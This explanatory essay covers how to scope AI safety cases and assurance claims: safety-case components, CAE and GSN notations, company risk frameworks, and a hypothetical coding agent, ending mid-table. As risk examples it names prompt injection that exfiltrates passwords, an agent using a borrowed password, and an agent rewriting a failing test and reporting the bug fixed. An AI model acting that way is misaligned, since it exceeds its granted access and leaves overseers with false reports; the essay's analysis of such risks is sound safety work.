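# How to state which risks an AI assurance claim covers, and how to scope a safety case

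## Assurance claims, safety cases and the meaning of scope

An assurance claim is a statement that a system or control has a particular property, made for others to rely on. Examples are "this lift can carry eight people" and "this language model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent". The people who rely on such a claim were usually not present for the engineering work behind it. They step into the lift or approve the model's release based on what the claim says.

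A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a rule that a person must approve each payment. Evidence consists of the observable facts that support a claim, such as test results or a mathematical proof. A risk class is a set of ways harm can happen that share a cause or a domain. Risk classes include misuse by people, misalignment (in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend), ordinary mistakes and cyber attacks. Evidence about one class often has no bearing on another. For example, a model that refuses every request to write malware can still delete the wrong folder by mistake.

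The scope of a claim is the risks, system, setting and period its maker intends it to cover. A claim that a lift is safe applies to people of ordinary weight, in that lift, while its cable is maintained, and it doesn't cover fires. These limits can go unstated because people have used lifts long enough to understand them. People have much less shared understanding of what a company means when it says an AI system is safe, so the company has to put the scope in writing.

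### Safety cases, from nuclear power to AI

When a claim needs more support than a sentence can provide, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. The usual wording comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a given application and environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes this standard.

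Safety cases formally entered British nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules did not push developers to assess safety comprehensively. A firm could follow every rule without considering what else might go wrong. Under the newer approach, the developer must argue that the system is safe, and the regulator judges the argument. In nuclear power, at petrochemical installations and on the railways, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses anyone to build or operate. Aviation and defence also adopted safety cases, and makers of autonomous vehicles did so later.

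Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether they reduce accidents, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Critics argue that an adequate case is so difficult to write and review that the exercise can create a false sense of assurance.

AI developers became interested in safety cases around 2024, and in 2026 they and a few research groups are still working out how to write a good one. Feakins and colleagues record that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI expect safety cases to be used mostly inside companies for now. A team might consult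 one when deciding whether to release a model, or whether its safeguards still suffice after someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past them) on social media. They also admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 28, 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards", and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that its guidelines do not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced. A company can adopt the process long before its documents would satisfy a nuclear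 regulator, and OpenAI had acknowledged in September that matching the nuclear industry's rigour would be hard.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers have borrowed the safety case well from other industries. In many AI safety cases, as they read them, the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing bad enough to prevent release, and concludes that it is safe. An aerospace engineer argues from design decisions made over the whole life of the system, and tests are only part of the evidence. The objection has some force because AI researchers justify safety cases largely by citing their use in industries like nuclear power. That precedent is weak support if AI developers adopt the name without the methods. Buhl and colleagues do describe a safety case as a living document that a developer begins during design and updates after release, so the objection applies mostly to what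 AI safety cases have contained so far and less to what their advocates recommend.

### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide the safety case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They illustrate what belongs in each part with a sketch about an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use. They do not claim that the sketch would be good enough for a real system.

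Objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, a system poses unacceptable risk if its probability of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people is at least one in ten million per year. An objective can also be a comparison, such as a manufacturer's commitment that its self-driving car will be at least as safe as a human driver. Both kinds of objective must concern outcomes. Claims about the product, such as "the design follows the standard", or about the process, such as "we tested with the best available methods", don't qualify because they can be true of a system that goes on to kill people.

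The developer uses arguments to explain why the evidence is enough, splitting the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The sketch uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If a model does have those capabilities, the developer can instead argue from control (safeguards stop the harm), from trustworthiness (the model reliably does no harm) or from deference (other AI systems have verified that it will do none). Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rest on inability but thought that later ones could not, since models would eventually cross the thresholds. Whichever argument the developer uses, the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is not.

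As evidence, the sketch lists capability evaluations with their methods and scripts, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), expert advice on where to set the capability thresholds, and a forecast of how much more capable the model may become after release. A reviewer has to check both that each result is sound and that it bears on the claim, because a sound result can still be irrelevant to the claim.

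Buhl and colleagues define scope as the conditions under which the case holds. The developer should specify the system and how people will access it, such as through an online interface or by downloading the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It should also list which later changes the case already allows for and which require a new case. The scope should include any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that some safeguard resists jailbreaks, or an excluded use like medical diagnosis. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a margin for additional training. Once improvements use up those margins, the developer must prepare a new case.

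Their scheme places the choice of risks elsewhere, under objectives, where a developer may restrict the case to a few risk domains. But someone who relies on the claim needs to consider the risks and the conditions together. For example, a case might cover help with biological weapons from a model that customers can only use online. That case gives no assurance about cyber attacks, and once the weights are public, it no longer gives any about biological weapons.

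General-purpose models make safety cases harder to scope, because developers have so far released them for open-ended use and nobody can assess every risk scenario individually. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to limit themselves to narrower safety cases for specific applications. But developers also have a commercial incentive to keep the scope wide, since that allows more uses.

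### Two notations, and defeaters

Safety cases can run long, and engineers have devised notations to keep the reasoning visible. One of them, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), makes the author write down the step that people tend to skip. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines the argument in CAE as a rule that bridges what we know or assume and the claim under investigation. Take an invented boiler controller:

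- **Claim:** the controller shuts off the burner before the water passes 90 degrees.
- **Evidence:** it did so in 200 tests on a bench.
- **Argument:** the bench boiler heats up at least as fast as any boiler in a customer's house, so a controller that is quick enough on the bench is quick enough at home.

Without the argument, the 200 tests show only how a boiler behaved on a test bench. Feakins and colleagues found the same problem in a published AI example, which cites evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

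Goal structuring notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, represents an argument as a tree. Rectangles hold goals, which are the claims. Parallelograms hold strategies, the ways of splitting a goal into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) gives a small example about the software of a heating system. The top goal is that the system is safe at all times. The strategy treats the system's two functions separately, which yields one goal for the control system and one for the monitor. A third goal is that the two functions are independent. This goal is easy to omit, but without it the argument would not rule out a single fault that disables both the control system and the monitor that should have caught it.

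GSN diagrams can also show scope. A rounded rectangle holds context, which, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing such diagrams automatically, includes the scope of the goal or strategy beside it. A hollow diamond marks a goal whose argument is unfinished. *PLACIDUS* (2024) gives an example based on model checking, an automated search through a model of a system for violations of a property. The top goal has four subgoals: the model represents the real system, the specification captures the intended property, the search found no violation, and the search procedure is sound. The example leaves the first subgoal undeveloped, so a reviewer can see immediately which part of the argument to question.

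The two notations use "argument" differently, which causes confusion. In CAE it is the single step from evidence to a claim, whereas Buhl and colleagues follow GSN and use it for the whole hierarchy of claims.

A defeater is a specific reason for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For the boiler, one defeater is that limescale slows the temperature sensor after a year, so tests with a new sensor are a poor guide to an old one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a table of defeaters for a frontier AI safety case. In one entry, two claims about what the model cannot do rest on the same proxy evaluation, so a flaw in it would weaken both. Another entry is that employees who keep working with an AI agent may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, which casts doubt on the claim that the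 developer has identified all residual risks (those that remain after the controls). The table marks this defeater as open, and as one that more evidence cannot settle. An open defeater does not necessarily invalidate a case. Many in this table would invalidate an argument based only on what the model cannot do, but they weaken this case less because it relies heavily on controls.

### A coding agent and a faulty claim

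A hypothetical company sells a coding agent, an AI system that changes software on a customer's behalf. The agent has four parts. A language model reads the customer's request and the existing code, and proposes what to do next. A tool layer of ordinary software turns each proposal into an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Before the action runs, a permission checker compares it with a list of rules and blocks it if a rule forbids it. Finally, a human engineer at the customer's firm approves each merge, the step that adds the agent's changes to the main code.

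The maker announces, "The agent is safe, because its code passes static analysis and its permission checker is formally verified." Static analysis automatically checks program code for known kinds of error without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do.

Suppose both facts are true. A customer asks the agent to tidy up a project, and the model classifies a folder of safety tests as clutter. The rules permit deleting files inside the project, so the permission checker correctly allows the deletion. The engineer skims a long list of changes and approves the merge. A month later, a bug that those tests would have caught reaches the customer's users, even though the static analysis was clean and the proof still holds.

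Against the four components, the maker's sentence has evidence and little else. "Safe" names no outcome, so there is no objective. The whole argument is the word "because". There is no scope at all, and a customer who wanted to rely on the sentence would have to go back to the maker with questions:

- **Safe from what?** The claim might concern mistakes like the deleted folder, customers who use the agent to write malware, attackers who hide instructions in a file it reads, or a model that works against its user.
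- **Safe where?** The maker has not fixed the version of the model, the tools it can call, the permission rules, or how carefully the engineer must read before approving.
- **Safe for how long?** The maker may replace the model next month, and a customer may loosen the rules tomorrow.
- **Shown how?** Somebody has to ask whether static analysis or the proof would have come out differently if the danger had been present, and how much a result about the checker can support a claim about the whole agent.

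Even with good answers, the maker would have to write a claim it can defend and state the exclusions and residual risks. The customer would have to decide whether that claim, together with any others the maker offers, justifies letting the agent work on its code. An outside reviewer would want to know what the maker had left out.

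## Deciding which risk classes the claim covers

To tell a customer what the coding agent is safe from, its maker has to choose how to categorize the risks before listing them. A risk that fits none of the categories can be left out of the claim by accident.

### Dividing risks by cause, domain or severity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks by cause. Misuse is when a user tells the system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. Misalignment is when the system itself knowingly causes such harm. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

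This division is useful because different causes need different controls. The cause also determines whether a person or model is looking for a way past the control. Suppose a permission checker blocks 99 of 100 kinds of dangerous command. An agent that picks a dangerous command by accident will probably pick one of the 99. An attacker will keep trying until they find the hundredth, and a misaligned model might do the same. So the checker protects much better against mistakes than against misuse or misalignment.

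But causes can be hard to establish. The coding agent made a mistake when it deleted a folder of safety tests that it had misidentified as clutter. If it had deleted them because they kept failing, so that it could report the job as done, that would have been misalignment. The command log would look the same in both cases.

A second way is to divide by domain, meaning the field in which the harm happens, such as biology or cyber security. Experts and tests already specialise by domain. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen without knowing why the model gave it. But lists of domains tend to include causes too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental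 risk and geopolitical risk. CBRN and cyber offence are domains, but loss of control is closer to a cause and could lead to harm in any domain. The paper also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent and reach, which readers can use to compare the risks.

When a list of risk classes mixes causes and domains, one incident can belong to two classes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by tightening both its security and its alignment requirements. A developer might have one team that tests whether its models help human hackers and another that tests whether they deceive users. Each team could reasonably assume that the other is responsible for testing whether a model starts hacking unprompted.

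Finally, risks can be ranked by the severity of the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. According to the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated how likely each level of harm was, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas that included physical harm, privacy and democratic norms. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. These ratings are the experts' opinions about the years up to 2030 and may prove wrong.

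Competitive dynamics, in which rival developers or states race each other at the expense of safety, are a structural risk that nobody can detect by testing a model. A company that lists only the risks it can test for will therefore leave out one of the three that these experts considered most severe. A severity ranking helps a developer decide where to focus effort, but not what kind of control to build.

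### The lists that companies and regulators use

OpenAI publishes two lists. The first is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own policy for severe risks. It has three Tracked Categories, for which the company tests its models and sets thresholds: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. To become a Tracked Category, a risk must meet five criteria:

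- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI also studies five Research Categories that don't meet the criteria: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

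The second list is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's announcement described the framework as applying the company's existing approach to specific regulatory obligations.

The two documents differ on how bad an outcome has to be. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A cyber attack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet the second threshold but not the first. If OpenAI said that a model posed no severe risk, a reader would need to know which document's threshold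 it was using.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act, names the same four risks as the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has thresholds for CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and AI research, and a more exploratory approach to misalignment.

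The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. The April version describes the policy's purpose as managing "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) refers to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, and to separate reports on the risk that a model sabotages the work it does. Other rules cover lesser harms. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic's updated usage policy, which takes effect in November 2026, deals with deceptive activity, weapons and surveillance.

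| Document | Main risks it includes | What it leaves out or treats as unfinished | How severe the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Leaves out persuasion; only researches nuclear and radiological threats, autonomy and undermining of safeguards | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
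| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Exploratory on manipulation and on most of loss of control | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research | Exploratory on misalignment | Severe, with no figure |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; sabotage by models | Leaves out manipulation | Catastrophic |
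| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No separate class for automated AI research | Systemic, with no figure |

The deleted safety tests would not appear on any of these lists. The harm is too small, it belongs to none of the domains, and nobody lost control of the agent. Classified by cause, the deletion is plainly a mistake, but none of the five documents has a class for ordinary mistakes. That omission is reasonable in documents about catastrophes, but it means a maker of ordinary software can't take its list of risks from them.

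A risk label can also be broader than the work behind it. OpenAI's second framework lists CBRN as one category, but the company builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and prioritizes biological tests. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it also uses the biological tests as indicators of chemical risk. Most of the CBRN testing is therefore biological, so readers of a safety case that claims to cover CBRN should ask about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately.

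The lists also change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anyone who defines a claim's scope by citing a company's list should therefore give the version. Some changes are easy to miss. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. A safety case that cited the standard only by name would have covered less after the amendment, even though its own text had not changed.

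### Narrow lists and orphan risks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The team scored each company on each criterion and gave a supporting quotation, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

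Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. On identifying risks, the median was 16%, and combining the companies' best practices would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified yet. They worked from fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence and had no defined process for identifying other risks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity.

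These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that actual practice may differ, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that the scoring involved judgement. The benchmark is also partly their own, because team member Siméon Campos led the earlier paper that proposed it. Several of the documents are now out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and OpenAI's second framework did not exist yet. The finding about unknown risks matters most here, and disagreements about scoring probably affect it least, because it is fairly easy to see whether a document describes a process for finding new risks.

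OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* has since given an example of why such a process is needed. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model it had trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

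Andrew Maynard criticizes companies for a different reason, which is that they leave out risks they know about. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (July 2026), he compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked it alongside cyber, CBRN and model autonomy, with a scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, explaining that such risks did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms and that it would handle them through its usage policies and misuse investigations. In May 2026 much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk itself had suddenly grown in the meantime, but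 regulators had begun to influence the list.

He concludes that the risks a company includes in its own framework depend on four filters: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone can audit the work, and how much working on the risk would disadvantage the company against its competitors. A risk that is filtered out may become an "orphan", which gets less attention than its importance to society deserves. He calls the gap between a company's list of risks and the regulators' list the "safety differential".

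The change on persuasion is well documented, because the versions are dated and anyone can compare them. The fourth filter, competition, is harder to establish. OpenAI's published criteria account for the first two filters, but companies' own documents are unlikely to reveal whether competition played a part. Company lists and legal lists are also less distinct than the term "safety differential" suggests, because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the regulations in California, New York and the EU.

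OpenAI has a serious case for a short list of risks. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most. OpenAI states in the framework that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. It has since added to that work with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), which started with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Measurable thresholds also make a promise easier to check. If a company commits to safeguards once a model can do a particular thing, outsiders can ask whether the model can do it. They could check much less if the company committed only to taking manipulation seriously.

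The critics' best reply is that a company commits to less on a risk once it leaves the list. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a Research Category. It accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this excuses the company. Maynard likewise grants that OpenAI still had responses to persuasion, but without published thresholds or responses it had committed to in advance. How easily a risk can be measured is also a poor guide to its importance. OpenAI now writes that monitoring a model after release may suit manipulation better than testing it beforehand, which is a reason to use a different method but has no bearing on how much harm manipulation could do.

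The two positions are easier to reconcile in an assurance claim than in company policy. A well-supported claim about one risk is more useful than an unsupported claim about ten, so a short list is fine. But a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight, and may assume the missing risks are harmless. The maker should therefore list the dropped risks in the document and state that the claim doesn't cover them.

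### From pathways to a scope

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current methods for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about risk priorities. It says developers frequently make no serious attempt to assess the set of risk pathways, which are sequences of events that lead from a system to a particular harm. Listing pathways first and sorting them into classes afterwards makes it harder to overlook a risk, because a pathway that fits no class stays on the list.

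**1. List the pathways.** Each entry should include what starts the sequence, what the system does and who gets hurt. For example, the topic "prompt injection" could become the pathway "a downloaded file contains hidden instructions, the agent follows them and sends the firm's passwords to an attacker", so that an engineer can look for the point at which to stop it. The maker of the coding agent can ask how each of the model, the tool layer, the permission checker and the approving engineer could fail, and how someone could abuse it. Published lists and past incidents will suggest more pathways.

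**2. Assign each pathway to a class.** Cause is usually the best first label, since the choice of control depends on it. The maker can add a domain label where the work needs a specialist. If two causes fit, the maker should record both and plan for the one that is harder to control. For instance, if it's unclear whether an agent would bypass a rule by accident or on purpose, the control should be good enough for an agent that does it on purpose.

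**3. Mark each pathway as covered, excluded or not assessed.** "Covered" means the maker claims the pathway will not lead to harm above the threshold and commits to producing evidence. "Excluded" means the maker has considered the pathway and makes no claim about it. "Not assessed" means the maker does not know how risky the pathway is. The customer gets no assurance from either of the last two, but an excluded pathway may be well understood, and the customer can arrange its own protection, whereas an unassessed pathway could be trivial or the worst on the list. Makers will be tempted to write "excluded" for both because it sounds more deliberate. Any pathway not on the list counts as not assessed.

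**4. Define the severity threshold.** The maker of the coding agent might set the threshold at a single incident that costs any one firm more than $100,000 or exposes the personal data of any firm's users. Data exposure is included because a leak can do serious harm long before it costs anyone money.

For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Pathway | Class | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
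| **Injected instructions.** A downloaded file contains hidden text, and the agent obeys it and sends the firm's passwords to an attacker. | Misuse (cyber) | Covered | The rules forbid connections to unapproved servers. |
| **Mistake in production.** The agent means to try out a change on a copy of the database, runs it on the live one and wipes a day's orders. | Mistake | Covered | The rules forbid commands on live systems. |
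| **Borrowed password.** The agent lacks access to a server, finds an engineer's saved password and logs in with it, exposing user data. | Misalignment or mistake | Covered | The rules forbid reading stored passwords. |
| **Deleted safety tests.** The agent takes the tests for clutter, and a bug they would have caught reaches users. | Mistake | Excluded | The rules allow deletions inside the project, so only the engineer can catch this. |
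| **Malicious request.** An employee of the customer has the agent write ransomware and uses it on another firm. | Misuse (cyber) | Excluded | The maker relies on the model's supplier to train it to refuse. |
| **Insecure code.** The agent writes a login page with a flaw, the engineer approves it, and a thief copies the user records. | Mistake (cyber) | Not assessed | The static analysis examined the agent's own code and none of the code it writes. |
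| **Unintended goal.** Training rewarded the model for passing tests, so it rewrites a failing test and reports the bug as fixed. | Misalignment | Not assessed | Nobody has looked for this behaviour. |
| **Fading attention.** Engineers at many firms come to trust the agent and stop reading its changes, and the same flaw enters hundreds of products. | Structural | Not assessed | The maker collects no data on how engineers' habits change. |

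The maker should classify injected instructions as misuse, because an adversary starts the attack and will try again if the first attempt fails. The fit is only rough, since the attacker is not the agent's user and the model is arguably making a mistake about whose instructions to follow.

The maker had announced that the agent was "safe", but it is now prepared to make a claim about only three of the eight pathways: mistakes, injected instructions and borrowed passwords. All three depend on the permission checker, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the reason for it, but they need different evidence. For mistakes, the maker could test the checker on a large sample of ordinary work, but for the other two it needs people who try hard to get past the checker. If the evidence for a pathway is too weak, the maker will have to change that pathway's mark.

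The threshold needs as much care as the marks. If the maker had borrowed the figures from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the claim would have sounded serious but meant almost nothing to a customer, because an agent could bankrupt the firm that bought it while causing far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The maker's own threshold also has a gap, because it applies to each incident separately. A thousand incidents that cost $20,000 each add up to $20 million, but none of them would meet the threshold. Whoever decides on the release will have to add up such losses within and across risk classes.

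Readers can also interpret the wording of a threshold in different ways. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. After readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance. Similarly, "costs more than $100,000" is ambiguous unless the maker says whether the figure includes the wages of the people who repair the damage, because a month of repairs by ten engineers could cost that much on its own.

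## Fixing the system, the setting and the period of the claim

The maker of the coding agent is now willing to cover three pathways: mistakes on live systems, injected instructions and borrowed passwords. A customer still can't rely on that list, because the maker hasn't said which parts of the product are covered, where the product must be running, or when the cover ends. These limits matter more for AI than for most software. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and the other software around it.

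### Where the system ends

The maker could draw the boundary around the bare model, around the model with its tools and permission checker, or around the whole service, including the engineer who approves each merge. Suppose it runs the agent on 10,000 ordinary tasks and counts the commands that would destroy something the customer needs. With invented numbers, the results might be:

- **Bare model:** it proposes 30 destructive commands. It can't run any of them itself.
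- **Model with tools and permission checker:** 10 of the 30 go through. The other 20 would have changed live systems, so the checker blocked them. The 10 are deletions inside the project, which the rules allow.
- **Whole service:** 3 of the 10 deletions reach the main code. The engineer notices the other 7 before approving the merge.

All of these are mistakes, and the maker could truthfully report 30, 10 or 3. A company that wants to build its own product on the same model needs the figure of 30, because it may not have a permission checker. The maker can answer for the figure of 10, since it supplies the tools and the checker. But the figure of 3 depends on an engineer whom the maker doesn't employ, so a customer whose engineer skims the changes will get closer to 10.

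The maker has in effect chosen the middle boundary. It excluded the deleted safety tests because only the engineer could catch them. It could cover those deletions by including the engineer in the system, but it would need evidence about how carefully its customers' engineers read, which it does not collect.

Including the engineer would also do little to reduce the risk from some other pathways. If an employee asks the agent to write ransomware, that employee may be the engineer who approves the merge. A command that wipes a live database runs before there is anything to merge, so the engineer cannot stop it.

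Adding memory also changes the system. If the maker lets the agent keep notes between sessions, the agent could copy a hidden instruction from a downloaded file into its notes on Monday and follow it on Thursday in a different project. Tests that start every session with an empty memory would miss this, because they test a system the customer no longer has.

A workable rule is to put inside the boundary everything the argument depends on that the maker controls. The maker should write down anything else the argument depends on as a condition. For example, all three covered pathways depend on the permission rules, which customers can edit, so the maker has to identify the assumed version in the claim.

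### An inventory of what the agent can do

The maker can't fix the boundary without a list of what is inside it. Many software companies already keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components that make up a program so that others can check them for known flaws. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, argue that such a list is not enough for an agent. It may reveal that the agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without anyone's approval. They propose an additional inventory of what the agent may access, remember, change and delegate. Some of its main parts are below, with invented entries for the coding agent:

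| Part of the inventory | What it records | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects and a risk tier for each tool | "Run command" can change or delete any file in the project |
| Memory and data | What the agent reads, how sensitive it is and how long the agent keeps it | Reads the whole project; keeps nothing between sessions |
| Credentials | What the agent's passwords and keys give access to | The project's code store only |
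| Autonomy and approval | What the agent may do alone, who must approve the rest, and whether there is an emergency stop | Runs permitted commands alone; an engineer approves each merge |
| Logs | Which prompts, actions and approvals the system records | Every command and every approval |

The full format also has fields for the agent's owner and purpose, the model's version, the standing instructions in its prompt, its network access and any other agents it works with. Any field can be marked "unknown", which is better than leaving it blank, just as listing a pathway as "not assessed" is better than omitting it.

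Dutta and Moharir tried the format on 13 open-source agents, including the coding agents Aider and OpenHands, and on 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. They could describe every agent in it. Using only an inventory in their format, a reviewer could notice 100% of the risk categories that applied to each agent, compared with 10.5% using something like an ordinary software bill of materials and 20.9% using an existing kind of inventory for AI models. Seven of the agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Dutta and Moharir treat this as a reason to review those agents first, not as a verdict that they are unsafe.

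The same two people chose the risk categories, decided which fields a reviewer would need for each, and designed a format with those fields in it, so its 100% score is less impressive than it looks. The low scores of the older inventories are more informative, because they indicate that a company could keep good records of its software components and still have nothing in writing about what its agent may do.

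The inventory can also help show when a claim is out of date. Dutta and Moharir made 33 artificial changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their software compared the old and new versions and identified the type of change every time. But they made those changes in the inventory itself. If a customer gives the coding agent an administrator's password and nobody updates the inventory, the software will not detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge this limit, describing the inventory as a record of declared authority that does not replace logs of what the agent does. The maker should therefore generate as much of the inventory as it can from the agent's actual configuration, and compare the rest with the logs.

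### Training, internal use and release

The same system can be safe enough in one setting but not in another. Developers distinguish at least three settings: training, use by their own staff, and release to outsiders. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a company has deployed a model once its own engineers use it for their work, even if no customer has used it.

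OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover one setting, training by reinforcement learning. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press, the safety documentation for a training run must cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another member of staff then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Finally, senior leaders review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

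The guidelines leave out deployment, so a training run could meet every one of them and its safety case would still give no assurance to an employee who connected the finished model to the company's email the next day. The separation between training and deployment isn't complete, since OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do during evaluations and internal deployment, but recording what a model does in a setting is much less than arguing that it is safe there. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought them far better than current practice if OpenAI implements them in full.

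OpenAI's post of November 2026 has a wider range. It describes three stages and explains that the company relies on different protections in each:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments; no live internet during frontier training | Containment and monitoring |
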